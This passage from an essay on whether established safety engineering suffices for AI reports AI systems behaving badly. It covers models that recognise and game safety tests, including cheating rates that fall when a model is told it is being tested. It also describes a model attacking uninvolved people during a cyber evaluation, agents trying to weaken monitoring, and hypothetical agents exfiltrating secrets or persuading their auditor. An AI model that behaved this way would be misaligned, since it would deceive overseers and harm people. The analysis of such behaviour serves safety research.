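The plans fix a weakness of the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines, which did not specify what evidence would justify changing the rules. They also create a new risk that a manufacturer will keep retraining a model until one version passes the test by luck. Suppose a retrained model that is no better than the old one has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The protocol therefore has to limit how often the manufacturer can reuse its test data. Even a good protocol covers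 only the changes the manufacturer thought of, and a model can still get worse because the patients have changed.

### Extension or replacement?

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) see these developments as mostly an extension of established safety engineering. Engineers had assumed that a system working as intended was safe, and they now check that assumption too. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the car industry "had perhaps overlooked the issue". But they acknowledge that it is proving hard to adapt safety practice to AI quickly enough.

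Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers often don't need to show that the AI itself is safe. They would let AI handle comfort and efficiency, and leave safety to simpler devices. A cable under the road could keep a car in its lane, for example, and radar with a few fixed rules could prevent collisions. This is the old idea of an interlock, and it works well when a simple device can recognize the danger. On a city street, the device would have to distinguish a person from a drifting plastic bag or brake hard for both. In tumor detection, no simple device can recognize when the model has missed a tumor, although a doctor can also read the scan.

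The opposing view is that learned systems replace the accident model behind the old methods. ISO concedes that the weaknesses ISO 21448 covers could be classified as systematic faults, meaning design mistakes, which would fit the old model. But engineers find and remove design mistakes, whereas a learned model always has some errors left. Engineers therefore also have to work out which situations turn those errors into harm, and how often, which amounts to using a different accident model.

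The change was new to the car standard, but Leveson had published her STAMP model in 2004, and the standard's bibliography lists her later book. Manufacturers still need the older methods because wires still break, and ISO tells them to keep using ISO 26262 for faults. Even together, the two standards may be incomplete. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites work that found they cover only a subset of the risks, particularly those from sensor limits and machine learning. ISO added a document specifically about AI in road vehicles in December 2024.

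None of this required a new safety principle. Slower roads give a car a larger safety reserve, a second braking system is redundancy, and ISO compares a driverless car's emergency stop to the older idea of a safe state. Engineers borrowed the accident model and added it to the old one. The novelty is in the methods: a systematic search for conditions that trigger errors, indicators for testing a safety case on the road, and advance approval of changes. This supports the weak reading of "no new safety principles". It counts against the strong reading, because careful use of ISO 26262 alone could not show that a learned system was safe, even though ordinary redundancy would probably have saved the woman in Tempe.

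## The argument that advanced AI needs no new safety principles

Engineers made driverless cars, which do only one job, safer by combining old principles with new methods. Some engineers and computer scientists think the same approach will work for AI systems that can do almost any job. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that the same general principles apply to AI as to any other system people depend on. They want engineers to design systems that use unreliable models safely, instead of trying to make the models themselves safe.

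Supporters of this view rarely set it out step by step, but it rests on four premises:

1. Safety belongs to the whole deployed system, including the people and organizations around it, and not to the AI model.
2. The general safety principles name no technology, so they apply to AI.
3. Engineers can treat a part they do not understand as untrusted and check it from outside.
4. Past disasters came from risks that people knew about but did not act on.

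Bloomfield and Rushby defend the first three. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) defend the first and add the fourth in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that no score for how well a model sorts cases can make a system safe. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score of this kind.

### Safety of the model and safety of the system

A phishing email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text can be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property*. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Email filters and lists of malicious websites can catch the link, so they are a better way to stop the attack.

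Kroll and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. An American healthcare model chose which patients needed extra care by using the cost of their past treatment to estimate how sick they were. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice that their choice of measure introduced it. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

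Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that a model should refuse some requests in any context, such as requests for sexual images of children. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements do not help anyone decide where a protection belongs.

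Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives other than the intended ones, is a harder case for the first premise. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security research institute, warns that misalignment can emerge inside the model during training, without any adversary, and may get worse as systems become more capable. In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defense still lies outside the model, because secure computers and well-protected infrastructure limit what any hostile program can do.

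A steamboat's safety also depended on its crew, pump and valves, but Congress still required boilermakers to use stamped iron plate. A flaw in a general AI model can weaken every system built on it, much as a flaw in one mill's plate could weaken thousands of boilers. The first premise, that a good model is not enough, is therefore true, but it is no reason to neglect the model.

### What AI companies mean by "safety"

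AI companies often call a model safe because of how it performs in tests of the model alone. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse them of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the engineers' vocabulary while changing its meaning. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer, and both authors work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry. They object to three uses in particular:

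| Term | What engineers mean | How AI companies use it, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from intolerable risk in a stated use | How well a model follows human intentions, or how well its developer keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system meets a target somebody has already set | A way of setting the target, or one protective measure among others |
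| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond | Probing a model for harmful answers |

Khlaaf and Myers West also object that the companies' targets lack numbers. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Engineers also grade protective systems by how rarely they fail when needed, and the highest grade allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A company's claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" contains no comparable figure for an assessor to check. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and let others decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept.

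This criticism is fair, but an AI company that published a precise probability of catastrophe might have no better basis for it than AECL had for the figures in its Therac-25 fault tree.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they separate alignment from safety. They argue that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, whereas safety concerns the resulting hazards. But a model that pursues the wrong objective is dangerous for much the same reason as a program that correctly implements wrong requirements, and Leveson blames such requirements for most software-related accidents.

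*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) offers a less accusatory explanation. In discussions of AI, the word "safety" has spread beyond engineers' traditional concerns to injustice, damage to democracy and human extinction, as well as milder harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli think the meaning grew partly because AI can cause kinds of harm that older machines could not. They think this benefits safety cases because writers now have to specify which harms they mean.

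People also argue over the wider meaning of safety. After Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". An opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research program, said the summit looked increasingly like "safety washing". But including human extinction hardly stretches the term, since safety engineers have always tried to keep people from being killed. The disagreement about extinction is over how much evidence of a danger engineers need before they should work on it.

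### Principles that name no technology

Kroll and colleagues do not think AI is so alien that engineers must reinvent safety. Like AI, large online services change constantly and fail in unexpected ways, yet companies keep them running with a discipline called site reliability engineering. Its main tool is the error budget. A service that must be available 99.9 percent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it uses up those minutes, the company holds back new features until the service is stable. Managers can override this rule, but Kroll and colleagues think it works because managers commit to it before they face pressure to release something.

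The example shows that an organization can control complicated software it does not fully understand. But outages are visible, usually reversible and common enough to learn from. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that site reliability engineers accept some failure, whereas safety engineers try to avoid certain losses altogether. A company whose model might help someone make a pathogen needs the second approach, because it cannot accept even a small epidemic.

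Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's accident model, STAMP, to AI without changing it. In one of his examples, the Dutch government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes. Officials had used software that rated people's risk of fraud and discriminated by ethnicity and income. In STAMP's terms, the software was a controller that could affect families through the officials' decisions, but it relied on illegitimate information about them. It had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family, and its goal included no limit to prevent one. Dobbe argues that designers who had treated a false accusation as a hazard would have given families a proper way to challenge it.

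These examples support only the weak reading of "no new safety principles". The argument's supporters do not claim existing methods are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for new methods of hazard analysis that cover slow harms as well as sudden ones. Khlaaf and Myers West say that a new technology often forces engineers to adapt their methods to its hazards.

A principle can also apply to AI even when engineers cannot act on it. Bloomfield and Rushby's central principle is that engineers have to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties they need, so testing is not enough. They believe ordinary software can meet this standard. They also say that nobody knows exactly how a learned model works, so engineers cannot meet the standard for the model itself. Engineers can try to meet it for everything around the model, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

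### Guarding a part that nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby would put guards around the model to check its outputs while the system runs. How well this works depends on how much of the system is AI:

| Kind of system | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|
| Mostly ordinary engineering, with AI for a task such as perception (a self-driving car) | Ordinary software, or a different AI where the guard also has to see |
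| Built for one purpose that depends on AI (logistics) | Guards and layers of protection designed for the hazards of that purpose |
| A general model with a thin layer of ordinary software around it | Probably more AI, although ordinary software can check some results |
| A general model that takes actions (booking travel or writing programs) | With difficulty, because even specifying a correct result is hard |

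Guards work best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. An AI planner might search through millions of delivery schedules, and a short conventional program could then confirm that the chosen schedule never requires a truck to be in two places at once. No such program can confirm that a summary of medical research is fair.

If the checker is also an AI model, it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby anticipate this and ask for checkers that differ from the main system and are demonstrably more reliable.

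Demonstrating that could take a lot of testing. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and its users will tolerate one in 10 million. The checker may then miss no more than one dangerous mistake in 1,000. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing this with 95 percent confidence requires the checker to catch

−ln(0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 3,000

of the model's dangerous mistakes without missing any. The model would have to perform about 30 million tasks to make that many. A large company could run such a test, and because it uses the model's own mistakes, it would count any that the model and the checker share. But somebody would need another way to recognize every dangerous mistake, or nobody would know when the checker had missed one. Testers could plant mistakes instead, although planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

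A guard that looks for errors also cannot stop harm that involves no error. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon while working as it should. Narayanan and Kapoor would place the defenses against this further from the model, for instance by having companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders. In another essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restricting access to AI models relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defenses across society, which is defense in depth on a very large scale.

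Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view that AI will change the economy slowly but not their view of its dangers. Thompson objects that AI develops abilities that surprise even its developers, which makes it hard to prepare the right defense. Some defenses, such as fixing software flaws faster, help against many kinds of attack, including unexpected ones. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers do not have to wait while organizations slowly adopt AI. They also say that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have done little about it. The outside check on these dangers is still mostly planned rather than in place.

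Narayanan and Kapoor expect misalignment to show up in minor jobs before anyone trusts a system with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Early use should catch a system that misbehaves openly, but a deceptive one could behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to look for deception.

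### Were the risks already known?

Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the dangers behind disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that it was too cold for the rockets to be safe. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department found that rising interest rates could badly hurt its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues see similar problems in AI companies, including rushed releases and safety reviewers who cannot stop a product from going out.

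Warnings are easier to recognize after a disaster. Dobbe describes this hindsight bias in accident investigations, which tend to focus on what an operator did wrong instead of what made sense at the time. Studying only failures adds to the problem, because it leaves out the warnings that preceded successes. Suppose engineers raise serious objections to half of all launches, and their objections do not predict failure at all. Half of the failed launches will still have followed an ignored warning.

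Some of Kroll and colleagues' examples do not fit the premise either. They attribute Chernobyl partly to interactions among parts that worked as their designers had imagined, and they report that the developers of the healthcare model were worried about bias but failed to see it. They also cite Perrow's theory of accidents, in which designers would probably have redesigned the system if they had foreseen the failure. Some disasters follow ignored warnings, but others, such as the Knight Capital loss and the Flash Crash, come as a surprise.

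A successful safety program is better evidence than another list of disasters. The US Navy created SUBSAFE after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Before the Navy certifies a submarine, the people who build or repair it must produce evidence that others can verify, such as measurements and test records, for the parts that keep water out and let the boat surface in an emergency. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. Kroll and colleagues count one loss among the submarines the program covered, the *Scorpion*, which was not certified and sank in 1968. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, which fits their warning about haste, although the Navy never established why it sank.

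SUBSAFE shows how much existing methods can achieve when an organization insists on evidence and does not let deadlines override it. But the Navy knew what to measure. Engineers can calculate the water pressure at a given depth and inspect a pipe joint to see whether it will hold. An AI company could copy SUBSAFE's discipline and still not know which measurements would show that a general model is safe.

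Kroll and colleagues would reply that a good safety culture also helps people find dangers they do not know about. One technique is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. Another is to appoint critics who look for the worst case. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that, in experiments, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the criticism as a formality. They say such measures can improve safety but never solve it.

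### How remote is highly general AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their advice for the AI of 2025 and systems "only a little more powerful". They thought AI with general, humanlike intelligence was remote and called the attention given to existential risks a distraction. But they accepted that an existential threat, even an unlikely one, would demand massive assurance, and they regarded current tests and built-in protections as trivial by comparison. They wrote that the response would have to come from outside the system, for example through "coordinated destructive resistance".

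By late 2026 their forecast looked much less secure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects on society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

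That gap supports the third premise for now, because AI is improving fastest on tasks where outside checks are easiest. A computer can often check a verifiable answer, but judging open-ended research takes an expert. If AI also becomes good at open-ended work, people will want to rely on it for the tasks that are hardest to guard.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend a broad set of defenses that centers on resilience and includes alignment. This is more cautious than Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to stop trying to align models. Guards, separate layers and safe shutdown would be useful however quickly AI improves. Giving up on alignment is riskier, because people would then depend on checkers that have to stay more reliable than the models they check.

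## The argument that advanced AI breaks what the principles take for granted

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that people could make AI safe by adopting practices common in other engineering fields. He counted himself among those who fear that AI could cause a global catastrophe, but he thought most of the others were badly wrong to reject these practices. A year later he wrote that the most important task was to write a specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

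Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, explains why he disagrees. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm. Some of his colleagues there built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and other equipment that could not be allowed to fail. He does not call himself an expert on their methods, but he saw roughly what they did:

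- They knew exactly what a device should do in every situation that mattered.
- They knew what conditions it would meet, such as heat, vibration and deliberate attack.
- They understood it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts.
- They compared these predictions with simulations and physical tests that produced many measurements, so that a mismatch could reveal something the theory had left out.
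- They checked every step of the construction, in an organization that investigated faults and near misses.

Byrnes is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as a person. His case that nobody can yet follow this list for AGI has four premises:

1. Established practice needs a specification, a known environment and a theory that predicts how the system will behave.
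2. A general AI is valuable because it does things that nobody specified.
3. Tests may not show how it will behave in use, because conditions differ and because it may notice the test.
4. Some failures would be permanent, so engineers could not learn from them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, reach a bleaker conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare AI far more capable than people with a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch, and with a nuclear reactor, which can run out of control faster than its operators can react. They also compare it with a computer under attack by people looking for any case its designers overlooked. They think that such an AI would combine all these difficulties, and that building it with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction.

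### A sensor and a company founder

Byrnes's colleagues could specify a sensor completely. It had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within a set margin of error, as long as the temperature and other conditions stayed within limits. Byrnes contrasts this with an AGI told to build a company and make $250 billion, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI would be so valuable because it could invent such things. It would do so in a world that had changed since its designers tested it, and too fast for people to review its decisions.

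Engineers have not always needed everything Byrnes lists. The developers of driverless cars never had a full specification of a pedestrian, and steamboat inspectors used pressure tests before anyone properly understood why boilers burst. But one car or boiler can hurt only a limited number of people, so engineers could learn from use. A full specification and a predictive theory are necessary mainly when the first failure would do too much harm.

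The claim about value is also open to question. In a reply to the essay, one reader points out that narrower systems can be worth a lot too. For example, an AI that proves theorems would speed up mathematics, and a computer could check each proof. In another exchange, Byrnes says there is an enormous financial incentive to build AI that can run innovative companies for years without help. That is a good reason to expect somebody to try, but people don't have to allow it.

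### Specifying what must not happen

Engineers can often specify what a system must never do, even when they cannot describe everything it should do. A reader familiar with Leveson's accident model, STAMP, gives the example of a device that lightning must not strike. Its designers can require that it never be outside during a thunderstorm, without describing what it does the rest of the time. Another reader suggests starting with the law, which already covers much of what people may not do.

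Byrnes doubts that a list of prohibitions would help. If an AGI follows only the letter of the list, it will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, the list could be as short as "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build an AGI that reliably obeys even that.

This reply leaves out prohibitions that something other than the AI can enforce. A bank can refuse any payment over $10,000 that lacks a human signature, however the AI interprets its instructions. This limit is an interlock, like the capital limit that Knight failed to connect to its router. Testers can also use a specification to decide what counts as a failure. According to another reader, AI companies already write long specifications of how their chatbots should answer requests for medical advice or for help with a weapon, and these specifications get longer as the models become more capable.

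Still, an interlock covers only what it can measure. Under the bank's rule, an AI could make 1,000 payments of $9,999 and move almost $10 million. A daily total would close that loophole but leave others, such as opening a second account. Boiler designers also leave gaps, but an AI, unlike a boiler, can search for them.

One reader proposes a switch, disconnected from any network, that cuts the power to the data center where an AGI runs. Engineers could make such a switch very reliable without knowing when they would need it. But somebody has to notice the danger and decide to act, which Knight's staff failed to do for 45 minutes. The switch is also useless if the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

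### Tests that a model may recognize

Byrnes compares testing an AGI in a safe environment to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometers per hour. A car that works 99.99 percent of the time there may still fail at high speed in cold rain. A reader had suggested first making AI models extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes accepts that this may be possible, but says reliability in one situation carries over to a very different one only if engineers understand the system well enough to predict what will change.

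A system can also behave differently because somebody is testing it. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic used a narrower measure, which counted only cases where awareness of a test affected a concrete choice. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcripts. Awareness affected a choice in 43 percent of them, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three other recent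 Anthropic models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Chinese models showed almost no evaluation awareness until recently but came close to American ones within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in a fraction b of its real tasks. In a fraction r of tests, awareness of the test affects its choices, and it then always behaves well. Testers will see danger at a rate of only b(1 − r). To show with 95 percent confidence that b is no more than 1 in 1,000, they need

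−ln(0.05) / (0.001 × (1 − r))

tests without a failure. That is about 3,000 tests if r is zero, 5,300 if r is 43 percent and 75,000 if r is 96 percent. If the model recognizes every test, no number is enough. The figure of 75,000 is probably much too pessimistic for Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Testers therefore need to know how awareness changes behavior, and cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

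Two pieces of research from November 2026 suggest that models can behave either better or worse in safety tests than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. The models that most often misjudged a test's purpose also showed the largest gaps between tests and real work.

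Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. It does not contradict the OpenAI finding, since the added line hinted at what the testers were measuring. But anyone who saw only the runs with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five.

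Models can make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models. They advise testers to take bad behavior seriously even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

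This evidence strongly supports the premise that tests can mislead. It does not show that tests are worthless, because researchers can compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. That comparison works only for dangers that would be tolerable if they occurred in real use.

### Learning from small failures before large ones

Byrnes expects AGIs to become faster, more numerous and more competent than people. If they then took permanent control and used it badly, nobody could correct the design. Suppose, as an invented example, that a technology has a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident each year, and that engineers halve the chance after each accident. If society survives the accidents, the annual chance falls to one in 80 after three of them. If society cannot recover from the first accident, engineers cannot make those repairs, and the chance of getting through 20 years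 without an accident is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

Engineers can learn the same lessons from near misses, with less harm, and gradual release might supply those near misses. A company that revises its estimates after an incident is learning from experience in the ordinary way. AISI's July incident led to a published investigation, and when Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1, it wrote that its assessment reflected increased uncertainty after disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

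But a model can do harm inside the company developing it long before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some recent incidents arose too early in development for tests of the final version to catch them. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Because Apollo evaluates AI models, it has a commercial interest in such work, but its point about timing holds regardless.

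Experience also has to carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, undetected misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. The limitations it lists for this analysis include that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

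Byrnes thinks gradual progress does not solve the problem. His analogy is that if people fear a nuclear bomb of a certain size will set the atmosphere on fire, it does not help to explode one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, and so on. This is right if each explosion shows only whether the atmosphere caught fire. It is less convincing if physicists can measure how close each explosion came to igniting it and have a theory of how that depends on size. Byrnes's own account of good engineering calls for tests that produce such measurements and not just a pass or a fail. Gradual release is therefore most useful if researchers can measure something that gets worse before a disaster. They could count how often AI agents exceed their permissions, for instance, although a deceptive model might keep that number low until it had more power.

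### Opponents who adapt

An AI that looks for ways around its limits resembles a hacker, and computer security has dealt with hackers for decades. Security engineers assume an intelligent opponent will study their defenses and change tactics. They give each program only the access it needs, separate important systems, and keep records to trace break-ins. Byrnes includes deliberate attack among the conditions his former colleagues designed for, so an adaptive opponent is not new to established practice.

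The comparison is only partly reassuring. Defenders usually repair a weakness after somebody finds or exploits it, so they have to survive each attack to make the repair. A hacker also starts outside the system, whereas an AI that runs a company needs access to the company's accounts, computers and staff to be useful. The closest human parallel is a dishonest employee, and companies rely heavily on supervision and audits to guard against one.

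AI is getting harder to supervise. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let AISI's researchers catch a model doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to weaken the company's monitoring of internal work. People can respond by limiting what the AI may do, but each limit also reduces its value.

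A reader who builds large computer services suggests redundancy. If 99.9 percent of the AIs in a data center behave well, people could organize them to check one another, much as institutions can stay honest even when some of their members are dishonest. But copies of one model are much less independent than the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so a situation that misleads one copy may mislead all of them.

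### The solar probe and the record of "this time is different"

Byrnes's former colleagues built a package of sensors and electronics for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. It worked even though they could not test it there first, which counts against any claim that engineers always need a full rehearsal. Byrnes takes the case to show that AGI will also have to work the first time in a situation nobody can rehearse. The probe's builders succeeded because they knew what the sensor was for, could reproduce the heat and the radiation separately on Earth, and had a theory that connected those tests to the real flight. The sun also does not react to the probe's design. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's behavior in a test relates to its behavior once it has real power.

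Some people distrust the whole argument because it depends on AI being unlike everything before it. In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) objects that believers can dismiss any comparison by imagining a future system powerful enough to break it. If a critic points out that rulers have long kept control of people they coerced, believers can reply that superintelligent AI will be more capable and more alien. No observation of present systems could then count against the premise that AI is different. AgentMa adds that philosophical arguments of this kind have predicted events badly. The Russian revolutionaries, for example, debated their country's future intensely but overlooked considerations, such as entrepreneurship, that now seem much more important to economic development.

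AgentMa is right to ask for evidence, but offers only a few examples of failed foresight and no count of how often such predictions fail. Expecting AI to resemble earlier technologies is also a prediction. A reader, Vivek S, replies that history is a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but a poor one to whether AI can do all human intellectual work. Electricity and television never could, but nobody had a clear way to make them do it, whereas there is one for AI. Part of the case that AI is different is now based on existing systems, since researchers measure evaluation awareness in models that people use.

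Earlier technologies did break particular assumptions, and engineers found something else to rely on:

| What engineers lacked | Technology | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| A full specification | Driverless cars | Millions of miles in ordinary traffic |
| Severe accidents to learn from | Nuclear reactors | Physics and data on how parts fail |
| A full rehearsal | Parker Solar Probe | Separate tests and a theory connecting them |
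| A predictable opponent | Computer security | Repairs after each new attack |

Each of these difficulties has arisen before, so none alone shows that AGI requires a break with the past. The strongest argument for a break is that AGI could have all of them together. Driving millions of miles to test a car works when a crash kills a few people, and repairing a system after an attack works when the attack is survivable. Physics helps when a known theory describes the system. If an AGI could cause permanent harm, recognize tests and act in ways that nobody can predict, none of these substitutes would work. Today's models do not completely fit that description, because most of their failures are small enough to study and researchers can partly read their internal activity.

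### The old practices as a bare minimum

Byrnes thinks engineers should keep their old practices, which he calls "the bare minimum" for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation. He thinks making AGI safe would be very difficult with them and hopeless without them. Achiam and Byrnes therefore agree that developers need a specification, a real understanding of the system and tests that can expose what they have missed, but they disagree about whether anyone knows how to get them. Achiam wanted developers to write the specification, while Byrnes thinks researchers first have to discover what it should describe.

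Byrnes suspects that it would describe an AGI's motives or disposition, since nobody can list the AGI's actions in advance. Tests would then have to measure the disposition and compare the results with a theory that also predicts what the AGI would do with far more power. He says that he does not know how to do this and that researchers are nowhere close.

Byrnes does not propose a new principle, and his argument is compatible with the weak reading of "no new safety principles", that the general rules still hold. It contradicts the strong reading, because developers who faithfully carried out every existing method would still lack the understanding those methods depend on.

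The old practices also cover cases where developers cannot meet them. The operator of a British nuclear plant may not carry out an operation without an adequate safety case. By the same standard, a company that could not explain why its AGI would be safe would have to wait until it could.

Byrnes doubts that the companies would do so. He sees the truth in Achiam's criticism as an indictment of OpenAI and its competitors, which he thinks lack the ability, culture and time for such work, and generally the desire as well. A reader with long experience of large computer systems adds that beyond about 99.9 percent reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last and makes it harder to add features quickly. He expects any company that makes those improvements to lose to competitors that don't.

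## What happened when existing methods were applied to frontier AI

While Achiam and Byrnes disagreed about whether anyone could apply established safety practice to AGI, other people were trying it on the AI models of the day, using hazard analysis, safety cases, graded containment and something close to a reactor risk assessment.

### A hazard analysis of an AI research agent

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when their models reach certain abilities. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that these frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to find hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius tried Leveson's method, STPA, on a published scenario in which an AI company uses an AI agent to write code and run experiments. The company does not know whether it can trust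 the agent, so other AI models and a human auditor check the agent's work.

1. Mylius listed six losses the company would want to avoid and started from a list of 18 hazards. The demonstration followed one of each: the company loses secrets because the agent sends sensitive data outside.
2. Mylius drew the control structure, which included the users, the software that passes work between the models, the auditor, and the team that can shut the agent down.
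3. For each control action, Mylius asked how it could be unsafe. The team might fail to shut the agent down during a theft, shut it down for no reason, act too late, or keep it off too long.
4. Mylius picked four unsafe actions and worked out how they could come about.

In one of the resulting scenarios, the team notices an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the company wants urgent research finished, and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the auditor to approve suspicious work, and nobody checks the auditor's decision. This requires that the agent has a way to influence the auditor and that the auditor can be persuaded. In a third, a command to clear the agent's memory between tasks fails because of a bug, and nothing confirms whether it worked. The Therac-25 had a similar gap, since no part of its program compared the beam with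 the turntable.

An earlier safety case for the same scenario had not made several of these causes explicit. But it was not meant to be complete, and unlike the fertilizer plant study, Mylius's study did not have two teams work separately. The demonstration therefore shows that STPA can find such causes, but not that other methods would miss them. Mylius acknowledges that another systematic method might do as well. The scenario was also hypothetical, and the analysis left out everything before the agent's deployment.

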